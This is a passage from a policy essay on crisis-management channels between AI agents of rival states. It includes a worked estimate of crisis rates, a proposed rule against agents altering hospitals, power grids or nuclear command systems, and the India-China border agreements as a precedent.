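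Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how strongly governments react. Suppose agents of two states have 100 serious encounters a year and 2 percent of them turn into crises, which makes two crises a year. If the channel halves that rate and encounters rise to 150, the states can expect 1.5 crises a year, still an improvement. If encounters rise to 250, they can expect 2.5 and would have been better off without the channel.

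Nobody has measured either effect for AI agents. One way to limit the risk may be to follow the 1972 agreement, which combined contact between the navies with rules against the most dangerous maneuvers. The equivalent here would be a rule that neither side's agents may change anything in hospitals, power grids or nuclear command systems, even while spying. Each state could check at least part of the other's compliance by looking for changes in its own systems.

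Governments may break such a rule when they most want to. India and China had agreements restricting forces along their disputed border, but they fought deadly clashes there beginning in 2020. CNAS notes that the agreements may still have saved lives, because the soldiers fought with fists and clubs instead of guns.
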